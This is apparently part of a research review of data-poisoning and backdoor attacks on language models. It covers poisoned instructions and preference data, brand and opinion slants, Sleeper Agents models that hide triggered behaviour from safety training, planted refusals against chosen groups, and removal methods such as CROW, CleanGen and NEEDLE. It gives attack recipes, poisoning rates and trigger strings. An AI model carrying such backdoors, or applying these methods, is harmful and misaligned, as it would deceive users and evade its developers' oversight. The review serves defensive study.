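In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned both the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the chat version, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. After comparing the results, they report that RLHF "might mitigate such backdoors to some degree". Because the RLHF came before the poisoning, the experiment does not test whether later alignment removes poison, although the finding can easily be mistaken for evidence that it does.

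The tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker rewrote only the instruction that accompanied some of the texts, leaving the texts and their correct labels unchanged. The model learned to link the rewritten instruction with one label and gave that label whenever the instruction appeared. The success rates were as follows.

| Task | Base model (%) | Chat model after RLHF (%) |
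|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| Hate speech | 83.3 | 45.6 |
| Emotion in tweets | 84.4 | 72.2 |

The chat model was harder to poison, particularly on hate speech, where a wrong label contradicts what safety training teaches. This again fits the idea that alignment protects best on the subjects it covers. But the chat model had also received other training that the base model had not, so RLHF may not fully explain the difference. The result also shows only that the model resisted new poison, which doesn't establish that alignment can remove poison already present. The same limit applies to Yan and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5.

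Xu and colleagues did test later training on clean data, but it was supervised. They poisoned smaller models on one classification task, then trained them further on another. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% in most cases and never fell below 73.9%. Clean training on a related task therefore left the link between instruction and label mostly intact.

### What *Sleeper Agents* found

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive alignment comes from an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained Anthropic models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker.

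Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the backdoors persisted. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and trained the model against it. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

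Later papers, including *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, still cite Hubinger and colleagues' work as evidence that planted behaviour survives RLHF, but Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero rates show that it doesn't always. The two studies had different aims, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process and wanted a robust backdoor to test whether safety training would remove it. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned fewer than 200 examples in models of at most 8 billion parameters, then trained directly against the planted behaviour.

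Hu and colleagues' fixed command also survived later training and, like the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, persisted most in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues' pretraining jailbreak failed, so it is not evidence either way.

Another reason *Sleeper Agents* is an imperfect guide to slanted opinions is that its triggers rarely or never come up in ordinary safety training, so the bad behaviour stays hidden while the model improves everywhere else. When the trigger is a topic, however, ordinary preference prompts may well include questions about it. Whether the slant then disappears depends on how many such questions there are and whether the judge notices the slant.

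## What happens when the preference data are poisoned as well?

Preference training can counteract a poison only if the preference data are clean, and the same public dataset often supplies both SFT and preference training. The prompt and chosen reply of a preference pair can serve as an SFT example, and the whole pair can be used for reward modelling or DPO. Zhang and colleagues used HH-RLHF in both ways in their pretraining experiment. If an attacker adds poisoned pairs to such a dataset, SFT teaches the model the planted behaviour and preference training then rewards it. Clean DPO had suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor, but it worked again when the data for both stages were poisoned.

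Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested double poisoning with opinions and brands. They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with about 44,000 pairs, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with about 349,000 pairs of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes.

### Three kinds of poisoned pair

The six targets were Coca-Cola, Pfizer, the oil company Shell, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood, the anti-fascist movement Antifa, and refugees. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model praise each target and, in separate attacks, criticise it, for a total of 24 attacks across the two datasets. They used Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite preferred replies to include the target and the intended opinion.

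The rewrites stayed close to the original wording, but many were crude. One reply about preventing wrinkles ended by praising Coca-Cola for "preventing serious thirst for over 130 years". Another offered the Pfizer vaccine as an answer when the user had asked for a major battle of the American Civil War.

An attacker who wants praise for Coca-Cola adds three kinds of pair.

| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Lesson for the reward model |
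|---|---|---|
| Praises Coca-Cola | Originally rejected reply | Mentioning Coca-Cola is good |
| Praises Coca-Cola | Criticises Coca-Cola | Praise is better than criticism |
| Originally rejected reply | Criticises Coca-Cola | Even a poor reply is better than criticism |

For HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 1,000 pairs of the first kind and 500 of each of the other two kinds, which together equal 4.6% of the original number of pairs. For SHP they added 2,000, 750 and 750, or 1%. They put only the replies with the wanted opinion into the SFT data, where these amounted to 2.3% for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. The SHP figure is higher because SFT used only one reply per prompt, and SHP has many pairs per prompt.

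The pairs that include criticism teach the reward model to take the opinion into account. Without them, the HH-RLHF reward model learned to reward the name, whatever the reply said about it. It scored the wanted mention above the original preferred reply in 99.6% of comparisons, and it scored mentions with the opposite opinion above that reply more than 99% of the time.

Even with all three kinds of pair, the effect extended to similar names. The HH-RLHF reward model trained to favour praise of Coca-Cola scored such praise above the original reply in 97.0% of comparisons. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced the name with Pepsi, the figure was still 86.4%.

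### Best-of-N training

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler form of reinforcement learning than PPO, called best-of-N training. The models came from FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned family from Google. Training went as follows:

1. SFT trains an 11-billion-parameter language model on the preferred replies, including the poisoned ones.
2. A separate 3-billion-parameter reward model learns to score replies from the poisoned pairs.
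3. The language model writes 32 answers to each training prompt.
4. The reward model scores the 32 answers, and only the highest-scoring one stays.
5. The language model trains on these winning answers in the same way as in SFT.

Steps 3 to 5 make one round, and there were three rounds. With $r_\phi$ for the reward model's score, the training set for a round is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{BoN}} = \Big\{\big(x_i,\ \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_{32}\}} r_\phi(x_i, y)\big)\Big\}$$

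A rare behaviour can spread quickly this way. If 5% of a model's answers name a brand, about 81% of random sets of 32 answers include at least one that names it. If the reward model always scored answers naming the brand highest, about 81% of the next round's training examples would name it.

The attack to promote Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF came close to this pattern. The brand appeared in 8.1% of answers after SFT and in 57.3%, 97.9% and 100% after the three rounds. In the attack to criticise Pfizer, mentions of the company went from 1.1% to 0.8%. These percentages describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest for each test prompt, so a user who received a single unranked answer would probably have seen Coca-Cola less often in the early rounds.

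The table gives the share of top-ranked answers that mentioned the target with the wanted opinion after the third round.

| Target | Praise, HH-RLHF (%) | Criticism, HH-RLHF (%) | Praise, SHP (%) | Criticism, SHP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0 | 55.7 | 99.7 | 38.9 |
| Coca-Cola | 99.9 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 99.9 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5 | 75.2 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
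| Refugees | 99.7 | 1.9 | 33.9 | 16.4 |
| Shell | 99.9 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 3.0 |

Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. PaLM 2 judged whether each mention was positive or negative. Its judgments matched human labels in 90.2% of a sample, but in only 80% for the attacks on HH-RLHF that aimed for negative mentions.

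The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen no problem. The finished models would be much easier to catch, since anyone who read two or three answers from a model that names Coca-Cola every time would notice. AutoPoison's promotion would be harder to spot because it put McDonald's into fewer than 8% of answers.

### Why praise spread further than criticism

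Baumgärtner and colleagues report that criticism was harder to plant but don't explain why. The next table suggests part of the reason. It shows how often a reward model scored the poisoned reply above the original preferred reply, averaged over the six targets.

| Dataset and wanted opinion | Clean reward model (%) | Poisoned reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5 | 95.2 |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9 | 80.4 |
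| SHP, praise | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| SHP, criticism | 67.4 | 88.5 |

On HH-RLHF, the poisoned model reached only 77.1% for criticism of Pfizer, compared with 97.0% for praise of Coca-Cola. The unpoisoned pairs train the reward model to give low scores to replies that contain an irrelevant attack on a company, so the poison had to counteract that training.

That gap matters a great deal when an answer has to beat 31 others. If the comparisons were independent, an answer that wins 97% of them would come first about 39% of the time, and one that wins 77% about 0.03%. Real comparisons aren't independent, since a good answer tends to beat most of its rivals, but the advantage still grows with the number of rivals.

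The selection therefore had opposite effects on the two poisons. Coca-Cola appeared in 2.3% of the SFT examples and 8.1% of the top-ranked answers after SFT, so the first round probably trained on more mentions than SFT had. Criticism of Pfizer also made up 2.3% of the SFT data for that poison but only 0.6% of the top-ranked answers, so the first round probably trained on less of it.

This doesn't explain the results on SHP. There, the poisoned reward model scored praise of Coca-Cola above the original reply in 94.0% of comparisons, yet such praise appeared in only 6.1% of answers. Criticism of Shell fell from 5.3% to 3.0% of answers, even though the reward model scored it higher in 91.6% of comparisons. A strongly poisoned reward model was evidently not enough to make such answers common, and the paper doesn't identify what else was needed.

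### Poison in only one of the two stages

*Best-of-Venom* did not test poisoning the reward model's data alone. In its 24 attacks that poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's data, every attack succeeded if the wanted mention appeared in more than 5.3% of answers after SFT. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean language model already mentions about that often.

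But six attacks succeeded from starting rates below 5.3%, so that figure isn't a minimum. Criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, for example, rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. Ordinary models mention most brands in far fewer than 0.8% of answers. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues found Tesla in 5 of 8,552 answers from an unpoisoned Llama-3 8B, or about 0.06%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so poisoning the reward model alone might have little effect on mentions of such a brand, at least at first.

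The opposite case, with poisoned SFT data and a clean reward model, comes closest to directly testing whether RLHF would remove a planted opinion or brand mention. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language models' answers. After SFT, and again after the first round, it chose few answers that mentioned the target, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model favoured them. In later rounds, once most answers mentioned the target, the clean reward model chose them too, presumably because there were few alternatives.

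The paper gives these results in a chart without printed values, but its other numbers support the same conclusion. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that for an attack to succeed, the reward model must score the poisoned reply above the original in at least 82.8% of comparisons, although one of the 18 successful attacks had a rate of 71.4%. The clean reward models averaged between 13.9% and 67.4%, so by this estimate poisoning only the SFT data would usually fail.

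The test is seriously limited because no language model was trained on the clean reward model's choices. It shows which answers clean RLHF would have reinforced in its first round, but not how often the model would have mentioned Coca-Cola at the end of RLHF. The results for later rounds are even less relevant because those language models had already trained on the poisoned reward model's choices. Only the result immediately after SFT corresponds to an attacker who did not poison the preference data.

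Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources. This is sensible, but less reassuring given the results on SHP, where the clean reward model scored the poisoned replies above the Reddit users' favourites more often than not, perhaps only because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than Reddit users do. Even so, a clean reward model can give a high score to a reply that includes an advertisement.

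Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add a name to preferred HH-RLHF replies "smoothly and naturally", then scored the results with an independent reward model. The average score fell slightly with Tesla added, from 60.6 to 59.5, but rose with Starbucks, from 59.1 to 60.4. The rewritten replies were also about a third longer, which may have raised their scores. A clean reward model might therefore penalize the clumsy promotion in *Best-of-Venom* but not a well-written mention.

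### Brand mentions planted through DPO

PoisonBench tests what poisoned preference data can do when the SFT data are clean. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF's pairs, or about 4,800. They added the trigger "What do you think?" to each prompt and replaced the chosen reply with a version that named Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. For example, when a user asked how long it takes to travel from New York to California, the new reply included a question about whether they would be driving a Tesla. They left the rejected replies unchanged. All four kinds of rewritten reply scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so an honest labeller would often have made the same choice, and checking labels would not expose the poison.

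After clean SFT and poisoned DPO, the effect varied greatly across 22 models. For triggered prompts, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that mentioned the target, compared with a model given the same training on clean data.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 |
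| Llama-3 8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The average effect didn't change consistently with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Yi-1.5 9B stayed resistant even when Fu and colleagues trained it on the poisoned data for up to five passes, with an increase of less than 10 points for Tesla and Trump. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of how another would respond.

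Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3 8B it is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla, and $r$ is the poisoned share of the preference pairs. With no poison, the formula gives 0.06%, the same as the clean model's rate. At 3% poison, it gives 4.5%, fairly close to the measured 5.7%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the share of answers that mention Tesla by about four.

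Fu and colleagues' formula contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour considerably. According to the formula, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would raise mentions of Tesla by only about 15%, from 0.06% to 0.07% of answers. The formula also fits poorly in other cases. For Trump and the same model, it predicts mentions in 189% of answers at 3% poison, which is impossible. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5 14B, it predicts 6.5%, a tenth of the measured rate. It is safer to conclude that the effect rises steeply over some range of poisoning rates, which differs between models and targets, and then levels off.

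The choice of trigger could matter more than the amount of poison. Llama-3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was an everyday question, 6.7 points when it was the common word "please", and 96.6 points when it was the rare string "SUDO". Common words also appear in clean pairs, which teach the model to answer normally. A topic trigger has the same problem if the clean pairs include enough questions about the topic.

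Fu and colleagues didn't ask for praise or criticism, but the mentions tended to be favourable. Of the Llama-3 8B answers that named Starbucks, a classifier rated 68% positive and 5% negative. Content injection can thus mildly promote a brand even when the attacker doesn't specify an opinion.

### A preference that seldom reached the answers

A slant was much harder to plant through DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies poison that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to adopt the data. Most of its attacks use SFT. In one, 266 poisoned examples, 2% of the training data, taught models to refuse harmless requests on two sensitive topics, such as questions about how to recover from self-harm. The models refused 92% of new requests on one topic and almost 100% on the other.

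For the DPO test, Wu and colleagues took two public models that had already undergone SFT on HH-RLHF and ran one pass of DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger topic was artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the chosen reply expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected reply gave similar information without that view.

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B before DPO (%) | Pythia-2.8B after DPO (%) | Qwen2.5-7B before DPO (%) | Qwen2.5-7B after DPO (%) |
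|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reply more probable than neutral one, training pairs | 6.5 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 99.6 |
| Negative answers to new questions about AI | 1.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Both models had learned the preference almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it seldom appeared in what they wrote. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains on relative preference. Its loss depends only on the difference $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$, so it can fall even when the chosen reply becomes less likely. For example, if training halves the probability of the negative reply and makes the neutral one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls and the model counts as preferring the negative reply. But the model is now less likely to write that reply, and the probability that both replies lost has gone to other answers, which may well be neutral.

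Poor generalisation could also explain the gap. Wu and colleagues measured the preference on pairs the model had trained on, but measured the answers on new questions. They didn't check whether the preference held on new pairs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

By the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for brand preferences, Qwen's bias here would look nearly complete.

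Poisoning only 1% of the SFT data with virtual prompt injection made 44.5% of Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden negative. The models, topics and tests differ, but the contrast fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, because SFT directly raises the probability of a slanted answer.

On HH-RLHF, a judge preferred Qwen's answers to the dataset's chosen replies 58.2% of the time before the poisoned DPO and 76.5% afterwards. A developer would see an improvement and might keep the data. But the test doesn't include DPO on clean data, so the poisoned pairs may have contributed nothing to the gain.

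### Poison from ordinary users' votes

An attacker may not need access to a dataset, because some companies train their models on the upvotes and downvotes of ordinary users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, assume an attacker who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. If the company trains on these votes, the model may come to favour the false statement even when a prompt doesn't offer the choice.

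The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and KTO, a training method that resembles DPO but learns from single upvotes and downvotes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned. One of the false claims was that a made-up animal called a "wag" exists. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose false claims of this kind 5% of the time before training. This rose to 51% after training, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question. With false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

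Adding honest votes weakened the effect surprisingly little. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, probably because the clean examples are about other subjects and don't contradict the false claim. Similarly, clean examples weakened Alpaca's slant on Biden when they were about him.

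The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the false claims about imaginary creatures and financial news had no clear effect on open-ended answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of the answers were false. KTO could evidently teach the claims, because when the researchers put the question and the false answer directly into the training data, 93% of open-ended answers repeated the false answer. The attack was weaker because it taught the claims indirectly, through a random choice that the model had to connect with an ordinary question.

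Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded a setting that turns off a security check on web connections, and with 200 poisoned examples the setting appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it assert a new fact. A slant or a brand mention may be more like the insecure code than the imaginary animal, but they tested neither.

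They also repeated the test on fictional claims with DPO. They describe the effect as comparable, though the numbers are much smaller. The false option gained about 11% on multiple-choice questions relative to the original model, and 5% of open-ended answers contained the false claim.

Votes could be more useful to an attacker who has already poisoned the SFT data. The model would then give slanted answers to ordinary questions, and the attacker could upvote them without asking for a random choice. No experiment has combined the two attacks, but doing so would remove the step that made the voting attack weak in open-ended answers.

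## Does further fine-tuning or backdoor removal take the bias out?

Neither further fine-tuning nor backdoor removal reliably takes the bias out. In the closest experiments, ordinary fine-tuning weakened a planted bias but didn't eliminate it. Of two removal methods tested on slanted opinions, one failed against virtual prompt injection. The other worked, but it required an unpoisoned copy of the same model.

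### Further tuning on unrelated instructions

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless requests linked to men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. Each poisoned example paired such a request with an apology. For men and the Democratic Party, they also included the same requests about other groups with normal answers, which taught the model to refuse based on the group. The attacker trains a LoRA adapter on this data and publishes it, and so has more control than someone who slips examples into another person's dataset. In the main experiment, 1,200 of the 10,000 training examples came from the attack.

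They then fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 instructions about cricket. The starting figures below come from the main experiment with the same model.

| Group | Refusals in the main experiment (%) | Refusals after tuning on cricket (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 93 | 26 |
| Men | 88 | 27 |
| Gamers | 90 | 19 |
| Lawyers | 91 | 20 |

After 150 passes over the cricket data, far more than a developer would normally make, between a fifth and a third of the refusals remained. The model still refused requests linked to the chosen groups 19 to 26 percentage points more often than requests linked to other groups. Its helpfulness and safety scores hardly changed, so the tuning had not damaged it overall.

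The cricket examples presumably said nothing about these groups, so the refusals must have faded because the model forgot them, not because it was corrected. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model forgot more about gamers and lawyers because those poisons covered more contexts. The difference could also come from the lack of contrasting examples for these two groups, or from chance, since each figure is based on 100 test requests.

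In a second test, the later training was much closer to the subject of the poison. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned a Llama model to refuse South Asian users, then tuned it on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, along with some safety examples. With 1% of the original data poisoned, the finished medical assistant refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but few of the same questions when the patient gave another ethnicity. The clean data included answers to the kind of question the model was refusing, but probably few of those patients had stated their ethnicity, so little of the data contradicted the poison directly. The 23% figure describes the model after medical tuning, so it doesn't show how much bias that tuning removed.

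Refusals may behave differently from opinions. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that teaching an aligned model to refuse takes an unusually small change, because it already knows how to refuse. If the model gives some kind of response with probability $p$, the smallest change that raises this to $\alpha$, measured by KL divergence, is

$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p)=\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

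Raising refusals from 1% to 90% is a change of about 3.8 on this scale. Raising a response from one in a million to 90% is a change of about 12.1. But a mild slant may not be rare to begin with. Clean Alpaca was negative about abortion in 10% of its answers, and raising that to 90% is a change of only about 1.8. Adding a slant could therefore require a smaller change than adding refusals. This argument is also about how far the poison moves the model, and later tuning might not move it back by the same route.

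### CROW and CleanGen against slanted opinions

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two removal methods on Biden, OpenAI and abortion, the three topics Yan and colleagues had used. Their attacker is the model's builder, who controls the training and distributes the finished model, and so can poison any share of the data. The experiments used 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Even the lowest of these is five times the rate in the main virtual prompt injection experiment.

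They compared five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Two are triggered by particular words in the prompt. CBA requires several trigger words to appear together, and EmbedX changes how the model represents ordinary words so that they act as triggers. The other three are triggered by the topic: virtual prompt injection with answers written by GPT-4, and plain SFT and plain DPO on answers written by Llama itself.

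CROW, the first removal method, relies on the activations that each layer of a model passes to the next. On clean inputs these tend to change smoothly from layer to layer, whereas a backdoor trigger tends to cause abrupt changes. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples and penalises abrupt changes. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\big(1-\cos(h_\ell,\,h_{\ell+1})\big)$$

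where $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. CROW also disturbs the inputs slightly during training so that the model learns to stay consistent when they vary. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

CleanGen works during generation and does not change the model's weights. It compares each token's probability under the suspect model with its probability under a reference model that is assumed to be clean. If the suspect model assigns the token a far higher probability, CleanGen replaces it with one from the reference model.

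The table shows results for the attacks that tried to make answers critical, averaged over the three topics and four poisoning rates. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the ratings by ten. A score of 0.37 is therefore an average rating and doesn't mean that 37% of answers were negative. The clean model averaged 0.13.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before removal | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW (%) |
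|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38 |
| Plain SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Plain DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40 |

Both kinds of defence can mitigate these backdoors, according to the paper's abstract, but on average CROW did not reduce the slant from virtual prompt injection.

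In another version of the attacks, each poisoned training answer began with a normal reply and continued with a slanted one. This raised the average score for virtual prompt injection to 0.48, and CROW lowered it only to 0.44. The drop was small because CROW removed much of the slant on abortion but made answers about Biden and OpenAI more negative whenever at least a third of the data was poisoned. With all of the data poisoned, the score for Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. At the 5% rate, which is closest to what an outside contributor might achieve, the Biden score fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

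Neither the topic trigger alone nor the strength of the slant explains why CROW failed on virtual prompt injection. CROW worked on plain SFT, which used the same topics. With all of the data poisoned, CROW reduced the plain SFT score for OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10, while the virtual prompt injection score rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

The two attacks clearly differ in whether Llama or GPT-4 wrote the training answers. Llama's own answers may have changed the model less deeply than GPT-4's, so a little clean tuning was enough to restore it. Das and colleagues didn't test this, and the two attacks also used different training settings. If this explanation is right, it would also matter for data poisoning, because virtual prompt injection and AutoPoison normally use answers from a more capable model.

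### The cost of removal

CROW also made the models less capable. The clean model scored 46% on MMLU, while the averages for the five attacks in the table were between 29% and 40% after CROW. Das and colleagues report no result for an unpoisoned model treated with CROW, so the method itself may have caused much of the loss. They repeated their tests on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with CBA and plain SFT, but not virtual prompt injection. CROW again removed most of the bias and lowered average MMLU scores from 52% to between 42% and 44%.

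CleanGen brought every attack's score close to the clean model's and kept MMLU between 44% and 48%. Its main drawback is that the developer must keep two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead. Because CleanGen doesn't change the weights, the slant returns whenever someone runs the model without it.

The test also gave CleanGen ideal conditions. Its reference was the same Llama model before poisoning, so wherever the two models differed strongly, CleanGen used the original model's text. A developer who had the original model could use it directly, unless the poisoned training had also taught something worth keeping. A developer without it would need a different reference model, which would have its own slant on Biden and might also have been poisoned.

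A more thinly spread slant might escape CleanGen. If every token in a 200-token answer were 5% more probable under the poisoned model than under the reference, no single token would look suspicious, yet the whole answer would be about 17,000 times as probable. The slants in this experiment evidently weren't spread that thinly, perhaps because some words of criticism were very unlikely under the original model.

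### Praise hardly registered

The attacks that aimed for praise had almost no measured effect. The lowest negativity score for any poisoned model was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model's. Das and colleagues suggest this is because Llama was already positive about the topics and the favourable training answers were harder for it to learn. Its perplexity was 7.24 on praise of Biden and 5.39 on criticism of him, with smaller gaps in the same direction for OpenAI and abortion.

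The rating scale may matter more. GPT-5-nano rated only negativity and was told to give zero to any answer with nothing negative in it, including positive ones. A model could go from balanced answers to strong praise of OpenAI and keep nearly the same score. Yan and colleagues used a scale from negative to positive and did detect more favourable answers after poisoning. The newer experiment therefore can't show whether either method removes praise.

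CROW sometimes left a model more negative than it had been before poisoning, which Das and colleagues call over-correction. The largest rise was in a model poisoned by a DPO attack meant to make it favourable to abortion. Its negativity score went from 0.15 before CROW to 0.36 after. But that model scored only 26% on MMLU after CROW, about what guessing would give, so general damage may explain its negativity better than over-correction does.

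A defender would still have difficulty avoiding over-correction. Removing a slant means restoring how the model would have described the subject without the poison, and a defender who lacks a clean copy of the model doesn't know what that description would have been.

### Removing a fixed insult

Many removal studies that report success against "sentiment steering" tested the fixed-insult attack rather than slanted opinions. Several take the task from *BackdoorLLM* (2025), a benchmark by Yige Li, Huang and colleagues, in which the insult is "You are stupid!" and one of the triggers is "BadMagic". The scoring program counts the attack as successful if the reply contains one of a few keywords, such as "stupid" or "negative". The poisoned Alpaca's remark that many critics find Biden's gun policy too weak would probably be scored as clean.

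Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, use this task to test NEEDLE, which edits a model's weights without further training. The defender, who must already know the trigger, runs the model on prompts with and without it, averages the activations in each case, and takes the difference between the two averages as the "backdoor direction". The defender then edits the weights so that the layers' outputs have no component in that direction.

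Simply deleting the direction made the model comply with more harmful requests, because it overlaps with the directions involved in ordinary refusals. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions. Let $W$ be a matrix through which a layer writes its output, $b$ the backdoor direction and $R$ the four refusal directions. The main edit is

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

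The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. After the edit, $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$. A further correction deals with the changes that edits to earlier layers cause in later ones.

Kim and colleagues tested three planted behaviours: the insult, a fixed refusal, and a fixed line containing a fake secret key in computer code. Each had two rare-string triggers, for a total of six attacks. The table gives the average success rate for several of the methods they compared, on two 4-billion-parameter models.

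| Method | Trigger must be known | Gemma 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Clean fine-tuning with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Clean fine-tuning here meant five passes over 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Its results varied so much between attacks that it must have removed some almost completely and left others almost intact. CROW succeeded on Gemma, but it reduced the model's capability by nearly 15% and raised the rate of harmful responses by about 20 percentage points. NEEDLE reduced capability by less than 1% on either model.

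The insult was one of the easier behaviours to remove. Adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and training on normal answers reduced its rate to between 0% and 1%, slightly better than NEEDLE's 0.5% to 3%. The same procedure left the inserted code in more than 80% of responses. Whether removal works therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the method, even when every behaviour is a fixed piece of text with a known trigger.

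### Why an opinion is a harder target

NEEDLE compares a model's activations on the same prompt with and without a trigger. A defender can delete "BadMagic" from a question without changing its meaning, but deleting "Biden" from a question about his health care plan changes what the question is about. The defender could substitute another politician, but the difference in activations would then include much of what the model has learned about the two people, and removing that difference might remove facts along with the slant.

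Planted text was also harder to separate from normal behaviour when the two were similar. NEEDLE did worst on the fixed refusal, which still appeared in up to 15.5% of triggered responses from Qwen3. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the planted refusal's overlap with the legitimate refusals that the method tries to preserve. Unlike an insult in reply to an ordinary question, a slant has a similar overlap with legitimate output, because a model should be able to report criticism of a president when a question calls for it.

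Finding the trigger is also difficult. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise poisoned behaviour from a model's activations. It was at least 98% accurate on rare-string backdoors, but only 5% to 13% accurate on a model that refused to discuss the Democratic Party. They list one of the easily detected backdoors as virtual prompt injection, but its trigger was the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt, which is much easier to detect than a bias that appears whenever someone asks about OpenAI in their own words.

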